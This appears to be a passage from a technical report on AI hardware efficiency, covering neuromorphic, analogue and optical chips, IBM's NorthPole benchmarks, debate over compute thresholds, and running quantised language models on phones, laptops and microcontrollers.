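Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model to set more of its internal values to zero, so that the chip could skip the weights those values would have multiplied. This cut multiply-accumulates per token from 307 million to 95 million and lowered the average test score from 41.9 to 39.7 percent. They project 224 tokens per second on Loihi 2 from the earlier figures for that chip, but did not run the new model on it.

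The result also affects how to count operations. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a model of this size needs 740 million operations per token. The sparse version needs about 190 million, so the rule gives only an upper limit.

Richter and colleagues call this family of models the only one with a billion parameters to have run on neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, but their Loihi figures are for the 370-million-parameter version. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) mentions a spiking language model of about 1.5 billion parameters that ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire. The model's developers reported almost 20 times the energy efficiency of a GPU.

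Spiking chips also need an ordinary computer to feed them data, and comparisons often ignore the time and energy this takes. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 simulated a small network faster and with less energy than either a desktop processor or a GPU. Its advantage shrank once the researchers included the time and energy for moving data on and off the chip.

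### Analogue arrays

An analogue in-memory array stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily the cell lets current through. The cells sit where the wires of a grid cross. The inputs go in as voltages, one per row. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), so each cell multiplies its input by its weight. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up. A converter then turns each column's total current into a digital number.

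The two-by-two multiplication from the first section shows how this works. For its first input column, the chip puts 5 millivolts on the first row of the array and 7 millivolts on the second. The array's first column has cells of 1 and 2 microsiemens (the unit of conductance), so its wire carries 5 + 14 = 19 nanoamps. The second column has cells of 3 and 4 microsiemens, so its wire carries 15 + 28 = 43 nanoamps. Both results are correct, and the array produces them at the same time.

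This process has no separate operations to count, but the array does the same job as a known number of digital operations. An array of 256 by 256 cells does the equivalent of 65,536 multiplications and as many additions in one step, or 131,072 operations. In 2023 IBM described a chip with 64 such arrays. In its fastest mode a step takes 133 billionths of a second, so the chip does the equivalent of 63 trillion operations per second.

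The equivalent count depends on the matrix, not the device. If a layer of the model fills only 100 rows and 100 columns, a step does 20,000 useful operations, however large the array is. If engineers read the array four times and average the results to reduce noise, the chip takes four steps to do the useful work of one. It is therefore better to calculate the count from the model than to measure it on the chip.

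Noise is the main weakness of these arrays. The conductance of a cell varies and drifts over time, so a weight is accurate to only a few bits. Developers can train a model to tolerate this and then copy the finished weights onto the array. Training on the array is much harder because it requires a very large number of tiny adjustments, many smaller than the errors in the cells. Writing to a cell is also slow and gradually wears it out.

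### Optical chips

In one common optical design, the brightness of each beam of light represents an input. Each beam passes through an element that lets through a set fraction of the light, and that fraction represents the weight. A beam of brightness 0.5 that passes through an element set to 0.4 comes out at 0.2, the product of the two. A detector then adds the results by collecting several beams and producing a current in proportion to their total brightness. A converter again has to turn this current into a digital number. Other designs also multiply a list of inputs by a grid of weights, but they do it by making beams interfere, so that they strengthen or weaken each other.

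Operations on an optical chip are therefore counted the same way as on an analogue array. An optical grid of 128 by 128 weights does the equivalent of 32,768 operations each time light passes through it. Beams of different colours can share one path, so some designs do several matrix multiplications at once, and each one adds to the total.

Light is hard to store, so optical chips keep weights and intermediate results in electronic memory and spend much of their energy converting between light and electricity. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran several standard AI models, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. Lightmatter reported a speed of 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second at about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU reaches about 2.2 trillion per watt with 16-bit numbers, based on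 its listed speed and estimated power, so the prototype was not more efficient than a current GPU.

### The NorthPole test

The best-known language-model result in this field comes from IBM's NorthPole, a brain-inspired digital chip that belongs to none of the three families. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes it as "near-memory rather than strictly spiking". Each of its 256 cores has its own memory, for a total of 192 MB, and the weights stay there while a model runs, as they do in Groq's LPU.

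In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) tested NorthPole with a 3-billion-parameter model, a shortened version of an IBM code-writing model. They put each of the model's 14 layers on its own card and split the output layer over two more, for 16 cards in one server. The system served 28 users at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and an answer of the same length. It produced 28,356 tokens per second in total, each user received a new token about every millisecond, and the cards drew 672 watts.

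The team ran the same model on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The table gives the results for single GPUs. Latency is the average time between a user's tokens, including a share of the time spent processing the prompt.

| Hardware | Users at once | Latency (ms per token) | Tokens per second per card | Watts per card | Tokens per second per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 0.99 | 1,772 | 42 | 42.2 |
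| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 406 | 700 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 3,347 | 700 | 4.78 |
| A100 | 1 | 3.55 | 282 | 400 | 0.70 |
| A100 | 64 | 20.06 | 3,190 | 400 | 7.98 |
| L40S | 1 | 4.15 | 241 | 350 | 0.69 |
| L40S | 64 | 21.32 | 3,002 | 350 | 8.58 |
| L4 | 1 | 9.26 | 108 | 72 | 1.50 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.34 | 1,381 | 72 | 19.18 |

NorthPole's headline result was 72.7 times the energy efficiency of the H100. This figure compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, which is the fastest but least efficient way to use a GPU. NorthPole was about 9 times as energy-efficient as an H100 with 16 users and 2.2 times as energy-efficient as an L4 with 64 users. It still had much lower latency in every case, and the L4 took 47 times as long per token. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure the GPUs' power at each number of users, so they used one power figure for each GPU. They acknowledge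 that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The effect is probably largest with a single user, when most of the GPU is idle.

The machines also used different number formats. All of them stored the weights in 4 bits, but NorthPole also used 4 bits for most of its activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. The GPUs used 16 bits for activations because the team knew of no GPU software that could do the whole calculation in 4 bits. NorthPole kept a few sensitive parts at 8 bits. The lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly on a Python coding test, from 30.0 percent for the 16-bit original to 29.2 percent for the NorthPole model.

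How much the formats matter depends on the number of users. With one user, most of the GPU's memory traffic is for the weights, which had the same format on both sides, so the difference in formats probably contributes little to the 72.7-fold figure. With 64 users, the GPU also has to read stored intermediate results for each user's conversation so far. For this model, these results take up about 7.5 GB in total at 16 bits when all 64 conversations reach full length, and would take up under 2 GB at 4 bits, compared with 1.5 GB for the weights. With equal formats, the L4 might have closed much of the 2.2-fold gap. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's results mainly to its fast on-chip memory and only secondarily to its lower precision, which is plausible for latency but less so for this energy comparison.

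A larger system better shows how much power a whole installation needs. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, put 288 cards in a rack that can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, this time with 8-bit activations. Each copy served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. One copy used 84 cards in six servers, which together drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 10,000 tokens per second. That is about one token per second per watt, compared with 42 in the first test, which used a smaller model and didn't count the power used by the rest of the server.

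### Whether compute thresholds apply

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that AI rules are written for hardware unlike neuromorphic systems. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, rests on the assumption that a model that took more computation is more capable and riskier. Neuromorphic chips compute with sparse events and may perform very few floating-point operations, so a powerful system could escape a rule that counts them. Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to this hardware.

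Their main evidence is the NorthPole test, which does not support that conclusion. They treat NorthPole as event-driven and suggest that it needed about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100. But both chips ran the same model by multiplying matrices of the same size, using about six billion operations per token. Each NorthPole core performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle with 4-bit integers. These are as easy to count as a GPU's operations, whether or not the legal term "floating-point" covers them. NorthPole's operations are not unusually energy-efficient either. Scholze and colleagues list it at 2.70 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 2.68 trillion for the Jetson Orin Nano and 2.73 trillion for an earlier Groq chip. NorthPole's advantage comes from how it moves data, which operation counts are not meant to measure.

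Kashif and colleagues also use a result about running a model to criticise a threshold for training one. IBM trained the test model on a trillion tokens with 16-bit numbers before converting it for NorthPole. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. Running the model on NorthPole doesn't change that total. For the later 8-billion-parameter model, DeBole and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs even for the final adjustment to lower precision.

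Chips that really do use spikes support the argument better, but their work can be counted too. Each Loihi 2 core has hardware counters for synaptic operations, memory reads and neuron updates, which engineers can read after a program has run. But the total depends on the data, so a developer cannot calculate it in advance from the network's size as precisely as on a GPU.

No developer has disclosed training a leading AI model on spiking, analogue or optical hardware, and the available machines are far too slow for it. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a spiking system of 64 linked chips that peaks at 64 trillion synaptic operations per second. Even if it could train at that speed and each synaptic operation counted as two ordinary ones, it would take about 2,500 years to reach 10^25 operations. Researchers have trained networks on spiking chips, as in *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic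 platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), but the language models described above were all trained on other hardware.

Kashif and colleagues would have a stronger case if a spiking system learned to match a leading model with, say, a hundredth of the operations. A compute threshold would then miss that system even if every operation were counted correctly. But a better training method on ordinary GPUs would cause the same problem. So far, the language models run on spiking chips have also been small and relatively weak.

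### Weights that change in use

Kashif and colleagues make a more convincing point about auditing. Some neuromorphic chips can keep learning after installation by adjusting their weights in response to what they sense. A device audited in January may therefore be running a different model by June, and identical devices installed in different places become different models. The data they learn from may also include recordings of people who never agreed to this use, and the developer may have no record of that data.

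This concern applies only to systems that learn in use. NorthPole keeps its weights fixed, as does the SpiNNaker2 software that Scholze and colleagues describe. A model that learned continuously on a GPU would be just as hard to audit. But fixed weights do not guarantee repeatable behaviour. Scholze and colleagues note that SpiNNaker2's processors can get out of step when overloaded, so two runs with the same input may differ.

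Kashif and colleagues propose logging the share of a device's weights that change over a given period, along with rules that take account of a system's architecture. Regulators could then require a device to slow down or stop if the share rose above a limit, without seeing the weights themselves. The log would show whether a device was still learning, but not what it had learned. Kashif and colleagues warn that microscopic differences in weights can change how a whole network behaves, so a device could stay under the limit and still become unsafe.

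When a network keeps learning while in use, it is also unclear when its training ends, but this hardly matters for the present thresholds. The example network, at 10^10 synaptic operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^17 in a year of continuous learning. Around 30 million such devices would together reach 10^25 in that year, but they would not be training a single model.

### NeuroBench

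Kashif and colleagues build on NeuroBench, an effort by about a hundred researchers from universities and companies to compare neuromorphic systems with each other and with ordinary computers. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tracks. The algorithm track measures a model independently of any chip. It records how well the model does a task, how much memory it needs, what share of its connections and signals are zero, and how many synaptic operations it performs. It counts multiply-accumulates separately from the plain additions that simple spikes require. The system track measures the speed and energy use of real hardware on a set task, including data preparation.

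The first results show that a spiking network can use fewer operations per pass but more in total. In a test of recognising spoken words, a conventional network processed a one-second recording in one pass with 7.85 million multiply-accumulates. A spiking network used only 365,000 additions per pass, but it needed 200 passes, for a total of 73 million. It was also less accurate, at 93.5 percent compared with 97.1 percent. In another test, networks predicted the finger movements of two monkeys from their brain signals. For one monkey, a spiking network matched the conventional one with 276 additions per prediction instead of 3,836 multiply-accumulates.

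Operation counts are also an unreliable guide to energy use, as *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) points out. NeuroBench's count leaves out neuron updates, and Timcheck and colleagues add that the algorithm track leaves out the energy used to send messages between cores, which can be large in big systems. The system track measures energy directly. Kashif and colleagues want regulators to require makers of small AI chips to publish the energy used per output on a standard task.

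Such a figure would let a buyer compare a spiking chip with a GPU, but it would be little help in judging danger, since an efficient chip can run harmful models as well as harmless ones. NeuroBench's first tasks, which include recognising keywords, detecting cars and pedestrians, and classifying background noise, are also far removed from the models targeted by compute thresholds. None of the tasks involves a large language model. The algorithm track's measures assume a digital system that works in time steps, and Yik and colleagues have yet to define them for analogue hardware.

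## Running models on laptops, phones and microcontrollers

A recent phone can generate at most about 15 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter language model, because its memory cannot supply the parameters any faster. Its processor can do enough arithmetic for several hundred. Memory speed also limits laptops and desktop graphics cards, although they generate tokens faster, and most techniques for shrinking models are ways around this limit. Microcontrollers run much smaller networks for other tasks and face different limits.

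### The bandwidth rule

A chip that generates text for one person has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token, because its fast on-chip memory is far too small to hold the whole model. This puts a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 4 GB, which gives these ceilings:

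| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Highest possible speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | 60 GB/s | 15 tokens per second |
| High-end laptop | 400 GB/s | 100 tokens per second |
| NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU | 3,350 GB/s | about 840 tokens per second |

The arithmetic takes the phone much less time. At two operations per parameter, each token requires about 16 billion operations. The NPU in the Xiaomi 15 from the first section peaks at about 8 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it could finish them in 2 milliseconds, while reading 4 GB takes 67 milliseconds. An NPU twice as fast would therefore generate text no faster.

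The same imbalance exists on desktop computers. Generating text with 4-bit parameters takes four operations per byte, while a typical desktop processor needs about 20 to be fully used, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

Real speeds fall somewhat below the ceiling. When Cai and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the Xiaomi, it reached about 80 percent of it. On the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA board, the software in *LazyWeights* (2026) used 40 to 64 percent of the available bandwidth. The same paper gives a fuller formula for the time per token:

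$$t\approx\max\left(\frac{S}{\beta},\ t_{\text{arith}}\right)+\frac{S_{\text{st}}}{\beta_{\text{st}}}$$

Here S is the number of bytes of weights the chip reads, β is the memory bandwidth, and t_arith is the arithmetic time. The last term applies when the model does not fit in memory. S_st is the amount read from storage for every token, and β_st is the speed of that storage.

The last term can easily outweigh the others. Suppose a phone has room for only 3 GB of the 4 GB model and reads the remaining gigabyte from flash storage at 2 GB per second. That adds 500 milliseconds to the 67 milliseconds each token already takes, and the speed drops from 15 tokens per second to fewer than two. A model slightly too big for a device therefore runs much slower than one that just fits.

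Arithmetic is sometimes the bottleneck. On the original Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board, *LazyWeights* found that reading fewer bytes saved little time because the processor was the slow part. Arithmetic is also the main limit on processing a prompt, as it is on data-centre chips. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt takes about 16 trillion operations, or 4 to 5 seconds on the Xiaomi's NPU at 45 percent utilisation. Writing a 256-token answer then takes at least 17 seconds. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), which measured 4-bit models on a phone, also found that generation took most of the total time, especially with larger models.

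Developers can use the idle arithmetic to get more than one token out of each pass through memory. Google's Gemini Nano v3, the model built into Pixel phones, now predicts several tokens ahead and checks the guesses together. Every correct guess saves a pass. This made the model more than 50 percent faster on the Pixel 9 and saved 130 MB of memory, according to ケータイ Watch's *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは* (2026). *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) explores another use of the idle arithmetic, generating several candidate answers in parallel and keeping the best.

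### How context length uses memory

The parameters are not the only thing a chip reads for each token. To avoid recalculating everything it has already processed, the software stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the conversation. This store is the KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives its size at 16 bits per number as

$$2\times L\times h_{kv}\times d_{\text{head}}\times n_{\text{tokens}}\times 2\ \text{bytes}$$

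where L is the number of layers, h_kv is the number of key-value heads (sets of keys and values) in each layer, and d_head is the length of each list. The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes in 16 bits.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that store lists of 128 numbers, so its cache needs 131 kilobytes for each token of context. At 4,096 tokens, the cache takes up 0.54 GB and lowers the phone's ceiling from 15 to about 13 tokens per second. At 32,768 tokens, the cache is larger than the 4-bit model itself, and the ceiling falls to about 7 tokens per second. At 131,072 tokens, it needs 17.2 GB, more memory than any phone discussed here has.

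Measurements on short contexts are consistent with this. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* found only a mild slowdown on a OnePlus 12 phone when prompts grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model with room for 4,096 tokens used about 2.6 GB of memory in total.

Model designers have greatly reduced the size of the cache by letting several attention heads in a layer share the same keys and values. Llama 2 7B, which lacks this sharing, needs a 2.1 GB cache for 4,096 tokens, about four times as much as its larger successor.

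### Quantisation

Quantisation is the most widely used way to make a model fit. The simplest method takes a small group of weights and divides them by one number, the scale, so that the largest weight becomes the largest integer available. It then rounds each result to the nearest integer. The chip stores the integers and the scale, and multiplies each integer by the scale when it needs the weights.

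With 4 bits, the integers can run from −7 to 7. If the largest of four weights is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Divided by 0.10 | 7.0 | −3.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Stored integer | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restored | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

If all four inputs are 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.45 to 0.50. In a real layer, each sum has thousands of terms, and many of the errors cancel out.

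One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If a fifth weight of 7.0 joined these four, the scale would rise to 1.0, and the four would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Developers therefore use small groups, each with its own scale. With 32 weights per group and a 16-bit scale, the scales add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model often uses 4.5 bits per weight or more.

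Some methods improve on plain rounding. GPTQ rounds some weights, then adjusts the others to make up for the error, while AWQ protects the small share of weights that affect the output most. Activations are harder to quantise. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, some activations are about a hundred times larger than the typical value.

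Models usually lose little accuracy at 4 bits. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than half a million evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. Converting both weights and activations to 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent when the conversion was tuned well, and converting only the weights to 4 bits did about as well. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning, in which small errors have more chances to accumulate. They found almost no loss with 4-bit weights, but a significant risk of losing accuracy at lower precision.

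Some developers now compress models to well below 4 bits per weight. In July 2026 the company PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The original takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, and a good 4-bit version takes up 18 GB, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). One version of Bonsai restricts every weight to −1, 0 or +1 before scaling and takes up 5.9 GB. The other allows only −1 and +1 and takes up 3.9 GB. PrismML gives their sizes as 1.71 and 1.125 bits per weight. Three possible values require about 1.58 bits and two require 1 bit, and a 16-bit scale shared by each group of 128 weights would add 0.125 bits per weight.

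PrismML, which makes these models, says they can still reason in several steps and use software tools. But Liu and colleagues' results give reason to expect larger losses on difficult reasoning than at 4 bits.

### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce the answers a larger model, called the teacher, gives to many questions. In a fuller version, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone.

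In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested how well small models perform after training on a large model's output. The large model, R1, has 671 billion parameters and solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a phone.

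DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This model scored 47.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for a distilled model of the same size. The distilled models took far less compute to train than R1 did, which complicates any rule that counts only a model's own training operations.

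Pruning removes parts of a trained model. The simplest kind sets the smallest weights to zero. In the four-weight example above, it would remove 0.12 and −0.04. Removing half the weights saves less than half the memory, because the chip also has to store the positions of those that remain. The two remaining 4-bit weights, each with a 2-bit position, take up 12 bits, compared with 16 for the full group. If the zeros fall in no regular pattern, most chips cannot skip them efficiently.

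Developers often shrink a model by removing whole layers, attention heads or rows of weights, which leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary model. The pruned model then needs more training to recover, usually by distillation from the original. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.3 to 60.5 percent. Another version, made by removing half the layers instead, scored 58.7 percent.

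In commercial work, developers combine these methods. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who builds models for phones, describes pruning models, shrinking individual layers by distillation, and sometimes designing a new model for phones and distilling the entire old model into it. The engineer also quantises activations when they use a lot of memory, and runs attention heads one after another instead of in parallel, which is slower on a GPU but needs less memory at once.

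### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small part of the model, the router, selects which ones. Using only a few experts reduces the bytes read per token but not the model's total size.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them per token. At 4 bits, it takes up 17.5 GB of memory, but only about 1.5 GB has to be read per token. The Snapdragon laptop from the first section has a memory bandwidth of 228 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 150 tokens per second with this model. With Qwen3.6 27B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the limit is 13. The larger model is therefore faster if the laptop has enough memory for it.

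Phones usually do not have enough memory to hold a whole mixture-of-experts model. In August 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* still reported that no practical model of this kind existed for a phone with 8 GB. Apple's new on-device model, Core Advanced, avoids the problem by keeping most of its experts in flash storage. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time.

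Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, worked out much of the model's design by monitoring disk reads, memory and power on a MacBook Pro. All 20 billion parameters fit in a 4.95 GB file, at about 2 bits each. Roughly 670 MB of the model stays loaded, and a cache brings in the experts that a prompt needs. The model picks new experts about every 32 tokens. If it picked them for every token, as most such models do, it would wait for flash storage far more often.

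Simon tested Apple's Core Advanced model on a Mac with 48 GB of memory. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its accompanying safety models were using about 2.1 GB of memory, while an open model of the same class needed about 16 GB. On a set of 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model Simon tried, but it was the least accurate of the four models. Apple's developer guide advises against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. A phone with less room for the cache might have to read from flash more often than the Mac did.

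### Splitting work with the cloud

The remaining option is to run only part of the work on the device. In *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*, Molloy describes the usual arrangement in 2026, in which a local model does routine work that needs a quick or private response, and harder or rarer requests go to a data centre. Apple pairs its on-device models with larger ones on its Private Cloud Compute servers. According to Simon, the app itself has to choose the server model.

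Deciding which requests to send to a server is hard, because a small model's wrong answers often come with no sign that they are wrong. The software may therefore decide by type of task. An app might summarise a message locally but send a question about tax law to a server. Sending a request gives up the privacy and offline use that are the main reasons for running a model locally, and it means that a feature on a phone may depend on a model that no phone could run.

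### What people can run in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares 39 small models and measures speeds on phones such as the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, each with 12 GB of memory. It counts a model as small if its quantised weights and a KV cache for 8,000 tokens fit in 8 GB. Each model's score is its average on five tests of tool use, following instructions, knowledge, science and mathematics. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models, collects the speed data, and Artificial Analysis says it has checked the method.

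According to *Mobile AI is different*, an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can reliably use only about 2 GB before the operating system may shut it down. At 4 bits per parameter, 2 GB holds just under 4 billion parameters, with no space left for context. This is consistent with *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, which reports that flagship phones in 2026 support models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

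Google's Gemma 4 E2B is a typical phone model. The standard file is about 2.6 GB and needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory, according to *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026). *Lokales KI-Modell* (Stegmüller) lists a 3.11 GB download for a version that runs on the accelerator in Google's Pixel 10 phones. Phone chips differ so much that the software often has to generate code for the particular chip after installation. On Apple's NPU, this can take over a minute for a large model.

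Laptops and desktop graphics cards can hold much larger models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) sets the limit for "low-compute" models at 30 billion parameters because quantisation increasingly lets models below that size run on cheap hardware. At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 GB. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in 2025, has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second.

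The table applies the bandwidth rule to several current models. The laptop is the Snapdragon machine with 32 GB of memory. All speeds are upper limits for a short context. Based on the measurements above, real speeds would probably be 40 to 80 percent of these limits.

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Phone, 60 GB/s (tokens per second) | Laptop, 228 GB/s (tokens per second) | RTX 5090, 1,792 GB/s (tokens per second) |
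| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-2.6B, 4-bit | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB | 46 | 175 | 1,378 |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 3.9 GB | 3.9 GB | 15 | 58 | 459 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 4-bit | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 13 | 51 | 398 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 4-bit | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB | does not fit | 15 | 116 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, 4-bit | 18 GB | 18 GB | does not fit | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B, 4-bit | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | does not fit | 152 | 1,195 |

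Speed also affects how well a model can do on hard problems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. A phone at the ceiling of 15 tokens per second can produce only 900 tokens in a minute. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes scores with a one-minute time limit, alongside scores with limits of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A model that scores well with unlimited time may be a poor choice for a phone if it needs long reasoning to do so.

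### Heat and battery

Phones have no fan, and the 10 to 12 watts in the first section's table is more heat than most can get rid of for long. When the chip gets too hot, the phone lowers its clock speed, so a benchmark that lasts a few seconds can overstate the speed of a long session.

The battery is less of a problem for occasional use. A large phone battery holds about 19 watt-hours. If the Xiaomi used 10 watts to run the 7-billion-parameter model, a 500-token answer would use about 0.5 percent of the charge. Running the model continuously at that power would drain the battery in less than two hours.

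During text generation, the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory, so it can often use less energy without losing much speed. *MNN-AECS* (2025) saves energy by choosing which of a phone's processor cores to use during generation. Running the model on an NPU can also reduce power use. Simon measured only 3.8 watts when Apple's model generated text on the Mac's NPU with the GPU idle.

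### The memory shortage

Memory has become scarce just as on-device models need more of it. Memory-chip makers earn more from AI data centres than from phones and PCs, and long-term contracts and AI orders now take up about half of available production capacity, according to a December 2026 forecast by the market-research firm IDC, reported in InternetUA's *Смартфони знову подорожчають* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026, to $586, and by another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682.

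IDC also expects phone shipments to fall by 14 percent in 2026 and by a further 12.6 percent in 2027. That would reduce annual shipments to 953 million, the lowest number since 2012, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. PC shipments will fall by another 11.2 percent in 2027, according to Hunt (2026) in *Think PC prices are bad now?*. IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, when new factories begin production.

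Cheap phones are the worst affected. IDC forecasts that shipments of phones under $200 will drop from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. Some makers are also cutting memory in expensive models. The Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro, according to *Mobile AI is different*. Better NPUs will not make up for the missing memory, so for the next two years, improvements in on-device AI will probably have to come mainly from smaller or more heavily compressed models.

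### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers typically have a few hundred kilobytes of memory and run at tens or hundreds of megahertz. Their usual AI tasks are detecting spoken commands, people in front of a camera, or unusual vibrations in a machine. A doorbell or industrial sensor may have to do this all day on a small battery. Sending the raw data elsewhere is often impractical. Molloy points out that a radio can use more energy to transmit a measurement than the processor needs to analyse it.

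A device that listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", first converts about a second of sound into a small grid showing how loud each range of pitch is at each moment. A neural network then slides small sets of weights across the grid to detect patterns, and scores each word it was trained to recognize. If the wake word's score is high enough, the device turns on a larger processor.

The standard network for this task has 38,600 parameters, which take up less than 40 kB at 8 bits each. It applies the same weights at many points on the grid, so it does about 5 million operations per pass, or roughly 140 per parameter, compared with two for a language model generating text. The weights also fit in the chip's own memory, so memory bandwidth is much less of a limit and arithmetic speed matters more.

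MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the main benchmark for such devices, MLPerf Tiny. It is aimed at chips that run at 10 to 250 megahertz and use less than 50 milliwatts for inference, about one two-hundredth of a phone's maximum power. It has five tests:

| Test | What the device has to do | Required quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword spotting | Recognise single spoken words | 90% correct |
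| Visual wake words | Tell whether a 96×96-pixel image contains a person | 80% correct |
| Image classification | Sort 32×32-pixel images into ten categories | 85% correct |
| Anomaly detection | Pick out abnormal sounds from a toy car | 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
| Streaming wake word | Detect the word "Marvin" in 20 minutes of noisy audio | At most 7 of 50 missed, with a limit on false alarms |

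The most recent round listed on MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* page is version 1.3, from September 2025, which introduced the streaming test. Four participants submitted 70 results, and 27 of those results include power measurements (MLCommons, 2025). On keyword spotting, a low-power STM32U3 microcontroller without an NPU ran more than 48 passes per second (STMicroelectronics, *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results*, 2025), which is more than fast enough to recognise words as someone speaks.

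Syntiant, which makes chips for always-on listening, reported the lowest energy use per inference in the streaming test. Its NDP120 chip, running at 50 megahertz, was busy only about 2 percent of the time, according to Syntiant (2025). The idle time extends battery life. A 0.7 watt-hour coin cell would last about 14 hours at a constant 50 milliwatts. If the chip drew that power only 2 percent of the time and almost nothing in between, the cell would last about four weeks.

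A faster chip can use more energy even though it finishes sooner. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) compared several microcontrollers and found that the fastest used the most energy for the same task. The one with the best performance per watt had a low clock speed and little memory. Comparisons between studies are less reliable, because some measure only the processor and others the whole circuit board. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) measures whole boards and subtracts their idle power, and it warns that its results are only loosely comparable with those from MLPerf Tiny.

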